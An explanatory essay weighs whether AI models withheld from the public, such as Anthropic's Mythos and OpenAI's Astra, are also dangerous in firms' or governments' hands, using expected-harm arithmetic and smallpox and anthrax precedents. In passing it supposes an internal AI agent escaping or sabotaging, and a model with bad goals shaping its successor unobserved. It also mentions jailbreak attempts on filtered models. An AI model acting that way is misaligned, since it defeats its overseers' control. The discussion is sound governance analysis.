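# Whether AI too dangerous to release is also too dangerous for firms and governments to hold

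## How a dangerous model comes to be held but not released

Most companies that train large AI models do so to sell access to them. A few have finished a model, concluded that the public could do serious harm with it, and kept it, or its most dangerous abilities, for themselves and organisations they chose. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. Anthropic reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it could, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. People can use this ability to fix flaws or to break into systems. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, under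 terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work.

Although the public could not use the model, Anthropic's staff had been using it for six weeks by then, and about 50 other organisations could now use it too. This raises the question of whether an AI model that is too dangerous to release is also too dangerous for a firm or a government to hold. People who answer yes fear that the holder will use it to seize or entrench power, lose it to thieves, or fail to control it. Others think it is safest with a careful holder.

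### Weights, safeguards and degrees of access

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. A developer with paying customers normally keeps the file on its own or a cloud company's servers, where users can only send questions and receive answers. The developer can monitor this hosted service, change it or switch it off. Some developers instead publish the weights for download, which makes the model an open-weight model. They cannot monitor, change or switch off the downloaded copies, because nobody can recall them. A model counts as released when the general public can use it by either route.

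Safeguards limit what a user can get a model to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the layers the company uses against cyber misuse: it trains the model to refuse forbidden requests, runs separate programs called classifiers to detect them, and searches past traffic for abuse so that it can disrupt the people behind it. Users try to talk their way past these safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. The developer doesn't need to jailbreak its own model, because anyone who has the weights can leave the safeguards out. Anthropic made a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview without safeguards to test for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, because testers can't tell how much a model could reveal if it refuses to answer.

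Access therefore comes in degrees.

| Who | What they get | A case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The weights, use of the model before anyone else, and versions with no safeguards | Mythos Preview inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026 |
| Government bodies and other outside testers | Time with the model, in some cases without its safeguards, to measure what it can do | Tests of Mythos Preview for cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks |
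| Vetted partners | A hosted service with some safeguards lifted, for agreed uses | Claude Mythos 5 in Project Glasswing |
| The public | A hosted service with the safeguards on | Claude Fable 5 |
| Anyone at all | The weights | GPT-2 since November 2019 |

A holder is a firm or government that has the weights or can use the model without the public's safeguards. An outsider is anyone who could use the model only if somebody released, leaked or stole it. The division is less clear than it looks in the table. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher risk, so two customers who pay the same price may not get the same help. Anthropic has planned a programme in which selected biologists use a model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the cyber safeguards on. Those biologists would be holders of the model's biology and chemistry abilities, but would have only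 the public's access to its cyber abilities.

### One set of weights, two products

The clearest example of a model that is both released and withheld dates from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes them as two configurations of one model, with the same underlying weights. They differ in what happens to incoming requests.

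When someone types a question to Fable 5, classifiers check whether it touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. They also look for work on building frontier language models and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. If no classifier triggers, Fable 5 answers. If one does, users of the ordinary apps get an answer from an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice of the switch. Programmers who connect directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic said that classifiers trigger in under 5% of sessions and that in the rest Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. On hacking tasks, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is in effect handling those requests.

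Partners with Mythos 5 get the same model as the public, but without the cyber classifiers. The weights that serve the public therefore also contain the abilities Anthropic withholds from them, and a filter separates the two products. Anthropic made the filter broad so that it could launch sooner. The filter sends most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the older model, and Anthropic conceded that this was stricter than it would like. Outside hackers in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (one method that unlocks everything) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first look.

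### The decisions in order

The practice began with a far weaker system. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the complete weights in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI made the decision itself at every stage. In 2026 developers have staged releases by changing the filters and the list of users instead of the model's size, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed eventually publishing the weights of the models described here.

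Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its own staff first. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, before letting employees use the model widely, it held a 24-hour internal review to gain some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February, and in the weeks that followed Anthropic measured how much the model's hacking ability had improved. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes results from an experiment in turning since-patched flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic re-ran the experiment.

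Anthropic announced on 7 April that it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to offer models of that class once it had better safeguards. The first partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits for the programme. Willison, a software developer, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is also a good way to generate publicity for it, but he thought the caution was warranted in this case.

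Anthropic kept the model off the market at its own discretion. It stated in a footnote to the system card that the decision was not required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The risks it assessed under the policy were known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research, and it concluded that the chance of catastrophe from these remained low. The assessment did not cover hacking by outsiders. An official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on that risk analysis, but the company decided separately whether to release the model.

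*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie, objected that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding alone which parts of the world's critical infrastructure would get protection first. Schneier and Lie did not object to the caution itself, and they believed Anthropic was acting in good faith. They also noted that OpenAI had just announced a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that it too would keep from the general public.

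On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so partners (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new partners came from more than 15 countries and added industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic required each of them to meet its security standards before getting access, and estimated that for most partners a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people. By then the original group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The total of about 200 partners was still far below the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need such tools. Anthropic wanted to move quickly because it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and feared they might release them without safeguards.

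Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, the partners and the security industry. A week later, it promised to widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government". Anthropic did not specify in either announcement whether officials could veto a partner or only gave advice.

In the post of 2 June, Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for general release of such abilities. Seven days later it said its new safeguards were robust enough and released Fable 5. The two statements seem to conflict. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic had asked in the earlier post for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and the ones it released with Fable 5 gave up a good deal of precision. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for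 general use*, pointed to the speed of the change, from a handful of permitted organisations to a public version in under three months. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview itself. The public version was a newer model, modestly better at cyber tasks, with a filter.

The June launch was again Anthropic's decision, though the company took some account of outsiders. Under a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet regulatory requirements, Anthropic engages external evaluators whose findings inform its launch decisions. The government could also compel the company to act, as it showed that same month when an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend both models for a time. Anthropic continued the pairing in September, when it issued Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which had the strongest cyber abilities overall of any models it had released.

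OpenAI reached a similar arrangement in a different way. On 7 August, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first published this framework in December 2023 to decide in advance what it would do as dangerous abilities appeared. A model is at the Critical level if it can either find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human involved, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

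OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. In a post on 1 September, it confirmed the designation, its first at that level. Its evidence included a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, during which Astra found and exploited two more flaws that nobody had reported. In the same post, OpenAI judged that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so it could release the model.

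OpenAI gave the model's full cyber abilities only to a small group it calls alpha testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Two days later it released the model itself as GPT-6 Astra. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme would get the model first, followed by paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days". OpenAI has a commercial stake in deciding who gets access to what, since it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, as Fortune (2026) reported.

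Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require this. OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra, and OpenAI then relied on the same framework to release the model. Under that framework, OpenAI requires protection against malicious users and against a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI notes that the second danger exists during internal development as much as after release. OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the evaluations and judged the result. Its announcement does not name the person or committee that made the final decision.

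## What the argument claims, step by step

Both companies justified their restrictions mainly by what outsiders might do with the models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching and research group fast.ai, had argued against this reasoning three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed government standards, and perhaps licences, for developing the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their restrictions themselves, but Howard's argument also applies to them because it starts from the difference between having a model and having a restricted service built on it.

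Howard thought that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who demands a guarantee must therefore keep most people away from the model itself and limit them to a narrow service, like the one OpenAI offered with ChatGPT. The people who run the service can still retrain the whole model for new tasks, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead tends to grow.

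Anyone who can't compete without full access then has a strong reason to get it. A rich organisation can train its own model, and Howard put the cost at about $100 million at the time. Others can bribe, blackmail or steal. Ambitious people can look for jobs at the firms that have the models, or in the government departments that decide who may have them. Howard expected the most powerful technology to end up with groups that could afford to train it or were unscrupulous enough to steal it, and he thought they could become more powerful than any state. He called such a gap in power "unsustainable" because large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies.

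The argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. If progress stalls, Howard thought, the same rules would merely be unnecessary and might let big firms bend regulation in their favour. He also believed that attempts to control AI would fail because weights are easy to copy. Copies that reached everyone would close the gap in power, so this belief is compatible with his fear of concentration only if copies spread unevenly. Howard predicted that they would reach governments, companies and organised crime but not ordinary law-abiding people.

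When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, people online made a shorter version of the argument, saying that if a model really is dangerous for anyone to have, it is dangerous for a company to have too. Not all of them wanted Anthropic to publish it.

### The five premises

In full, the argument needs all of these:

1. In outsiders' hands, the model's abilities would do unacceptable harm.
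2. Holders also have motives to misuse those abilities.
3. Exclusive access removes the counterweights that would otherwise stop a holder, such as rivals with equal tools and overseers who can see what is going on.
4. Holders can lose the model to thieves, or lose control of it.
5. No available constraint on holders reduces these dangers enough.

Howard expected AI companies that began with good aims to fill up with people who are expert at chasing profit. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, adds a more immediate possibility, that employees will secretly misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski gives a small real example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its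 model's answers to users who seemed to be training a rival, and dropped it after researchers complained. Konwinski considers many leaders of these firms thoughtful and serious, but says good intentions don't amount to a system of governance.

Governments have their own motives. In June 2026 the White House responded to a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 by imposing export controls that made Anthropic withdraw both its new models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls for scrutiny of such restrictions because officials may be able to use them as political leverage over the industry.

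Others might still be able to stop a holder with a bad motive, so the argument needs the claim about counterweights. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) makes that claim about as strongly as anyone has. Assuming that developers can make AI do what they intend, it argues that the balance of power could not conceivably survive if one corporation or government introduced a closed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, whereas groups that all had such systems could keep each other in check. The period of exclusive access may also be long. Apollo Research warns in *All Governances Papers* that companies will probably use their most advanced systems internally for prolonged periods before release, and may never release some of them.

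Still, unequal power alone is not a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from concentrated access to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. One explanation is that a small group could use AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose refusal might otherwise stop a coup.

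The premise that no constraint is good enough is easy to overlook. Without it, the other four premises support close supervision of whoever has the model, but not the conclusion that nobody should have it.

### "Too dangerous" for whom, and compared with what

Pharmacists keep drugs that it would be reckless to sell to anyone who walked in, but nobody concludes that pharmacists shouldn't have them. The law licenses pharmacists, inspectors check their stock, and holding the drugs gives them no prospect of governing the country. Howard's point is that AI may give its holders that prospect, but this has to be shown from facts about AI and its holders, since the danger of selling it to the public doesn't establish it.

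The short version of April 2026 makes a mistake by using the word "anyone" ambiguously. "Dangerous for anyone to have" can mean that harm follows if everybody has the model, or that harm follows whoever has it. The damage from releasing a model depends heavily on the worst few of the millions of people who get it, while the damage from holding it depends on the few organisations that have it. A finding that the public would do great harm with Mythos Preview supports only the first meaning, because it is not evidence about whether Anthropic would.

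Calling a model "too dangerous" is incomplete without specifying who has it, under which constraints, and compared with what. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly argues that the long dispute between supporters of open and closed AI tends to conflate what a system can do with who gets it. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay from mid-2026, says that if a model is too dangerous for broad access, it makes sense to ask whether it is also too dangerous for internal use, and that the answer could be no.

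*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) measures the danger of an openly published model by its "marginal risk", which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. The danger of a firm or government holding a model should be measured the same way. An intelligence agency that already has excellent hackers gains less from Mythos Preview than a firm that has none, and the agency's misuse of the model should count only to the extent that the model made it worse.

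### Comparing holding with releasing

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the trade-off in words: keeping powerful AI in few hands might reduce terrorism, but it could worsen inequality of power if governments and corporations misuse it. A little algebra shows what would settle the matter. Let

- R be the expected harm that outsiders do after a release;
- M be the harm if a holder commits some grave misuse, such as seizing power;
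- q1 be the probability of that misuse when the holder has exclusive access, and q2 the probability when others have access too;
- t be the chance that the model leaks to outsiders even though the holder tries to keep it.

If the holder keeps the model, the expected harm is q1 × M from the holder plus t × R from outsiders who get it anyway. If the holder releases it, the expected harm is q2 × M plus R. Holding is worse when the first total is larger than the second, which rearranges to

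**(q1 − q2) × M > (1 − t) × R.**

The left side is how much more dangerous exclusive access makes the holder. The right side is the harm by outsiders that holding actually prevents. R appears only on the right, so a large R strengthens the case for holding. The argument against holders starts from the premise that R is large, which works against its conclusion unless the same abilities that make R large also make M large.

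Suppose R is 100, M is 100,000 and t is 0.3. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Invented case | Expected harm if held | Expected harm if released | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 = 0.5%, q2 = 0.2% | 500 + 30 = 530 | 200 + 100 = 300 | Releasing |
| q1 = 0.25%, q2 = 0.2% | 250 + 30 = 280 | 200 + 100 = 300 | Holding |

In the upper row, exclusive access raises the probability of grave misuse by 0.3 percentage points, and the formula gives 300 against 70. In the lower row, the increase is 0.05 points and the formula gives 50 against 70, which reverses the conclusion. The two sides are equal when the increase is 0.07 points.

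The formula leaves out second-order effects, including differences between kinds of leak. It assumes that a leak does all the harm of a release but restores none of the counterweights, roughly as when criminals steal the weights and keep them to themselves. If a leak instead put the weights online for everybody, it would have the same effects as a release, and t would drop out of the comparison. Holding would then be worse only if (q1 − q2) × M exceeded all of R. With the invented numbers, (q1 − q2) × M is 300 in one case and 50 in the other, while R is 100, so neither verdict changes.

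### What would go into the numbers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a way to estimate the outsiders' side. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success, then subtract what the same calculation would give without AI. They multiply the result by a factor for the form of release, which is 1 for a public hosted service, lower for a service for vetted users, and can be higher for open weights. R therefore differs between a filtered product like Fable 5 and the downloadable weights of the same model. Anterola and colleagues call their cyberattack figures illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a figure. This gap matters because an engineered pandemic is among the worst harms R has to cover.

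A single t is also too crude, because outsiders differ in whether they can get the same abilities another way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore models two groups separately. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its behaviour or use a foreign equivalent. Ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain software, often can't. The baseline assumes, for illustration, that adversaries wait 1.05 years on average for an adequate substitute and defenders wait 1.43 years. Under the paper's waiting-time formula, about 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute within a year, so the restriction would hold back a larger share of defenders than of adversaries.

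This is close to the uneven spread that Howard predicted, but Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release. Casual attackers have almost no other route to the ability and would gain nearly all of it from a release. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted open weights. Each was best under some assumptions, and how often depended heavily on the ranges he allowed for the inputs. The main case hardly accounts for the danger from the holder. Commey allows for one-time losses under controlled access, including "political capture", but he sets them to zero in the baseline and varies them only in later runs. A policymaker who used only the baseline would therefore leave out the left side of the inequality.

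That left side depends on q2 being smaller than q1, which some people deny. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) concerns systems that could improve themselves or help to create superweapons. It argues that AI strong enough to counterbalance the leader's is unlikely to be too weak for those purposes, and concludes that the fewer people who control AGI at first, the better. If each extra holder might do something terrible, sharing could raise the total danger. The essay makes an exception for near-term models, which it says might well be worth spreading. Sharing a model like Mythos Preview is less likely to be fatal, which makes the argument against exclusive access more plausible, but M may be smaller too, which makes it less plausible.

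Sharing may also fail to produce counterweights. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out that weights are of limited use to people who can't afford the computing power to run them at scale, while a few companies and governments could run better models at a far larger one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds open weights more likely to increase competition among firms that build applications than among those that develop the models, where the effect is more uncertain. Having several holders is an intermediate option, but *AI centralization and the One Ring* notes that a handful of projects could collude, and that three holders are very few even if they don't.

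A filtered public product such as Fable 5 does little to bring q1 down to q2. The filter keeps R low by withholding the cyber abilities from the public, so most of the gap that worried Howard remains.

### Accidents count against building the model

People often cite theft and loss of control together as reasons why holders are dangerous, but the two affect the comparison differently. Theft affects it through t. In the lower row of the table, where holding was slightly better, if t rose from 0.3 to 0.9, holding would prevent only 10 units of harm while adding 50. Poor security can therefore make release the less harmful choice, because keeping a model secret prevents little harm if it is likely to be stolen anyway.

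Accidents in internal use mostly cancel out of the comparison between holding and releasing. Suppose an AI agent working inside the company might escape or sabotage something, with an expected harm of 40 units. The developer uses the model internally whether or not it releases it, so both columns rise by 40. In the upper row, holding goes from 530 to 570 and releasing from 300 to 340, so the difference is still 230.

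The cancellation is only rough. Outsiders who run a released model can also have accidents, which counts against release. But the forecaster Eli Lifland argued in *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026, that release can make loss of control less likely. He expects companies to use each model to develop the next. If a model with bad goals does that work unobserved, the next model may end up with the same goals, and by the time anyone tests it for public release it will be too late to intervene. Wide use of the earlier model would give researchers and governments a chance to notice the problem. Lifland also thought release could make loss of control more likely, because other developers can use the model to speed up their own research. He called this plausibly the biggest downside of release. He guessed that the benefits outweigh it overall, but he was far from confident.

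The only way to avoid harm from accidents is not to use the model, or not to make it. Making a model can be dangerous, as METR explains, because an AI agent may misbehave during training, and somebody may steal the weights afterwards even if the developer never runs the model again. Howard disagreed, arguing that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity" because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But his own prediction of bribery and theft depends on the fact that weights can be stolen whether or not the developer runs the model.

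### What the arithmetic can't settle

The verdict depends on whether exclusive access raises the danger by 0.3 or 0.05 percentage points, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of that increase. No company has yet used AI to take over a country, so there is no frequency to measure. People can reason about motives and safeguards and judge that exclusive access raises the danger, but they can only guess which of the two figures is closer.

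This problem is worse when the harm is a permanent seizure of power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that AI could make totalitarian rule last much longer, since such regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness like the death of a dictator. Someone persuaded by this might raise M from 100,000 to 10 million. A gap of one in 100,000 would then give 100 against 70 and favour release, so the result would depend on a probability far too small for anyone to estimate. A supporter of holding can likewise reverse the result by including a small chance of an extinction-level pandemic in R.

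Releasing a model and withholding it may also both be impossible to undo. A company that holds a model can publish it next month, but it can't recall published weights, so it has a reason to wait when the numbers are unclear. That reason disappears if the company uses the waiting period to make its own position permanent. A rule of always taking the reversible option doesn't help much when people disagree about which option is reversible.

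Small risks also accumulate when companies repeat the decision for every new model. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than what came before, could add up to a substantial risk. The risks of holding models accumulate in the same way. If each of ten models carried an independent extra 0.3% chance of grave misuse by its holder, the extra chance over the series would be about 3%.

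Some objections to exclusive access aren't about expected harm. Konwinski objected to Anthropic's silent policy because the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". METR holds that people have a right to understand what developers are doing when it puts them at risk. Someone who believes this would object whatever the value of q1, even if the holder were certain to behave well.

### Release it, don't build it, or bind the holder

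People who accept all or most of the premises still disagree about what to do, because "too dangerous to hold" can mean that holding the AI is worse than releasing it, worse than having no such AI, or too dangerous without supervision.

Supporters of release have to show that the gap between q1 and q2 is large enough, and that people who receive the model can use it to check the holder. The general benefits of openness aren't enough. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which is sympathetic to openness, lists more competition, access for poorer countries and a wider set of overseers among those benefits, but states that they do not by themselves determine whether a developer should publish a particular model.

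Lifland and Konwinski hold milder versions of this conclusion. Lifland tentatively thought that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it, because he saw little risk of a global catastrophe from a model at that level. For stronger models, he expected delay to reduce misuse in the short term but thought its effects over roughly one to five years were unclear. He recommended against delaying public release unless the developer also slows its development and internal use. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a well-funded research commons, so that scientists outside a few companies can work on the most advanced systems.

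In the invented example, holding the model causes 530 units of harm and releasing it causes 300, so **not building it** is better than either. This comparison is misleading if another developer builds the same thing a few months later, or if the lost benefits are large. The conclusion therefore requires a way to stop other developers and a reason to trust whoever stops them. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a site campaigning for a ban, argues that governments already prohibit dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that restricting one more research programme would add little to their power.

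Howard thought enforcing a ban would require surveillance of personal computers, since volunteers could pool them to train a model. This was more plausible when he put the cost of a leading model at about $100 million. Konwinski now puts it in the billions, and a project of that size is harder to run on home computers and harder to hide. Cheaper training methods could still prove Howard right later. A ban might also apply only to some models. METR wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do and to avoid building it if they couldn't handle it safely. Lifland notes that a model too risky to use even internally might be too dangerous to train.

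Someone who concludes that **rules should bind the holder** rejects the premise that no constraint is good enough. In the upper row of the table, rules that cut q1 from 0.5% to 0.25% would reduce the harm from holding to 280, below the 300 from releasing, without giving outsiders anything. METR's suggestions include earlier testing, monitoring of internal use, better security and protection for whistleblowers. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* applies the idea to Mythos Preview, arguing that it was right to control access but that Anthropic should not have decided who got it. Citizens of a middle-sized country might find their own cybersecurity agency a more credible recipient than partners chosen by an American company.

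Rules of this kind must take effect while the holder is still weak enough to be made to obey them, and outsiders need a way to check whether it obeys. The rules are hardest to apply to governments, which can change the laws that bind them and classify evidence of their violations.

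## Smallpox, nuclear weapons and stockpiled software exploits as test cases

Governments already hold things they would never let the public have, including smallpox virus, nuclear weapons and software exploits that give secret access to other people's computers. If anything too dangerous for the public were also too dangerous for a state, no state should hold any of these. Most states have accepted that conclusion for biological weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and forbids its members to develop or stockpile them. The states with nuclear weapons and software exploits have rejected that conclusion for both, and governments have argued for decades about what to do with the last stocks of smallpox virus.

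### Smallpox

The World Health Organization puts the death rate from smallpox at up to 30%. The last known natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, but laboratories still had the virus. On 24 August 1978 doctors in Birmingham, England, diagnosed the disease in Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer who had not been abroad for at least a year. She died on 11 September. Her mother also fell ill but recovered.

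Parker worked at the university's medical school, one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, had no doubt that Parker had caught a strain used in that laboratory. Shooter suggested that the virus had most probably travelled through a service duct to the room where she made telephone calls. Experts disputed that route when the university was on trial for safety breaches, and the magistrates dismissed the case. Nobody has established how the virus reached her.

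After smallpox escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the British government set up a group of experts to advise on work with the most dangerous germs. The group's inspector spent half a day at the Birmingham laboratory in February 1976. The inspector saw nobody working with the virus, although the laboratory's records show considerable work that day. The inspector also did not check the rooms against the detailed safety code. The rooms lacked the airlock and shower that the code called for. The group approved the laboratory anyway, partly because Henry Bedson, who ran it, had a reputation as a careful scientist.

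Bedson then became head of his department and handed the experiments to a doctoral student. She told the investigators that he never supervised her work with live smallpox. The laboratory planned to give up smallpox at the end of 1978. In the hurry to finish, it examined 22 more strains, and staff did some of the work outside the safety cabinet. Nobody told the advisory group that the strains had arrived. Shooter believed that one of these strains infected Parker.

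These holders did not want to harm anyone. The inspection was shallow, and conditions worsened afterwards as the work grew and a deadline approached. Shooter concluded that laboratories should not rely on human skill and behaviour in place of physical barriers. An AI developer under commercial pressure could similarly let its safeguards weaken after an outside evaluator has approved them.

Governments responded to such escapes partly by cutting the number of holders. A survey after the London deaths found smallpox virus at 19 establishments in Britain. Today only two sites in the world are allowed to keep it: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the VECTOR institute in Siberia, Russia.

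Some people wanted the last two stocks of the virus destroyed. Kreeger, in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, reported that a ten-member WHO committee had unanimously judged that the danger of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the value of research on the virus. In 1996 WHO's member states decided to destroy the stocks in June 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed doing so. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* records that its expert advisers favour keeping the virus for research on smallpox and the related disease mpox, and that member states endorsed this in 2024. Member states plan to review the matter in 2029 or sooner.

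The dispute is largely about what use the live virus still has. The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?* quotes the physician Gareth Williams, who argued that researchers have sequenced many strains, can make the important proteins without the virus, and have learned little from the stocks in 30 years. Grant's *Researchers* describes three scientists who wanted more research before any destruction. Their leader, Inger Damon, worked for the CDC, which keeps one of the two stocks. That doesn't make her wrong, but institutions that hold something dangerous often supply the experts who judge whether it is worth keeping.

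The published smallpox sequences also weaken the case for destroying the remaining stocks. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. If a skilled laboratory could rebuild smallpox too, destroying the stocks would remove the risk of a leak from Atlanta or Siberia but would not guarantee that nobody had the virus.

Outsiders have some check on the two holders. WHO oversees all research with the live virus and inspects both sites. It calls the inspections biennial, though its *Biosafety inspection reports* lists none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap the COVID-19 pandemic may partly explain. Inspectors went to VECTOR again in November 2025 and to Atlanta in April 2026, so the arrangement has survived very bad relations between Russia and the West. Other governments can also object to a holder's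 plans. Global Health Watch's *4.09 Smallpox eradication* describes their alarm in 2005 at American plans to genetically engineer the virus.

But inspectors visit only the places they know about. In 2014 staff clearing a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The Soviet Union worked on smallpox as a weapon while it supported the campaign to eradicate the disease. In 1971 an outbreak beside the Aral Sea killed three people. Investigators have linked it to a weapons test, and it became widely known only in 2002. VECTOR itself once belonged to Biopreparat, a Soviet germ-weapons network that posed as a civilian organisation.

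### Anthrax

Biopreparat began work in 1974, two years after the Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons. The military had its own plants. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Officials said the victims had eaten or handled contaminated meat.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the outbreak to a military microbiology plant instead. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers identified cases from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews and a list the Russian government used to compensate families. They worked out where 66 of the patients, including a few survivors, had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. All but nine had been in a narrow strip running about 4 km south from the plant, and three of those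 nine lived in it.

Five of the patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, beginning on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip that day but hardly ever again that month. Sheep and cattle died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Workers had complained about clogged filters before. Senior officers learned of the accident but did not tell the city. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that local health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known what they were dealing with.

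The accident exposed a deliberate abuse, a forbidden weapons programme, that the Soviet Union's rivals had failed to prevent even though the United States was watching closely. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, American analysts went back to their satellite pictures and intercepts after press reports appeared, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. The United States could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, but the convention had no inspectors who could prove it. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

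Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 infected people in the community and 29 caused deaths. Calculating an accident rate from this count would require knowing how many laboratories worked safely and for how long. The count is probably too low, given how long the Soviet government kept its own accident out of such lists.

The anthrax letters of 2001 raise a different problem, because a careful institution can employ a dangerous person. In September and October, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone, using spores descended from a flask in his charge. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

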